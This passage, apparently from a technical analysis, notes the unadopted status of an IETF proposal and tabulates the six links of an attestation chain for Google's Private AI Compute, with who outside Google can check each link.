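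The proposal is still an individual submission with no official standing. No IETF group has adopted it, and it will expire on 20 March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

The table below applies the six links of the chain to Private AI Compute, based on the 2025 review and Google's announcements up to late 2026. Some links need more than one check.

| Link | What has to be true | Who outside Google can check it |
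|---|---|---|
| 1. Source to binary | The binary came from the source code that auditors read | Only people with Google's permission |
| 2. Binary to endorsement | The endorsement makes all the necessary claims about the binary | Only people with Google's permission |
| 3. Endorsement to trusted key | The signing key is one of Google's keys for that component | Only people with Google's permission |
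| 4. Endorsement to public log | Google has published the binary's digest | Anyone |
| 5. Running machine to digest | Borg Prime's rules allow only endorsed software | Only people with Google's permission |
| 5. Running machine to digest | Borg Prime has never authorised anything else | No one |
| 5. Running machine to digest | The TPUs have no hidden way to copy data | No one |
| 6. Session key to machine | The server can use the private key that matches the phone's built-in key | Anyone, since the phone checks it |
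| 6. Session key to machine | Keystore has never used that key for an unauthorised server | No one |
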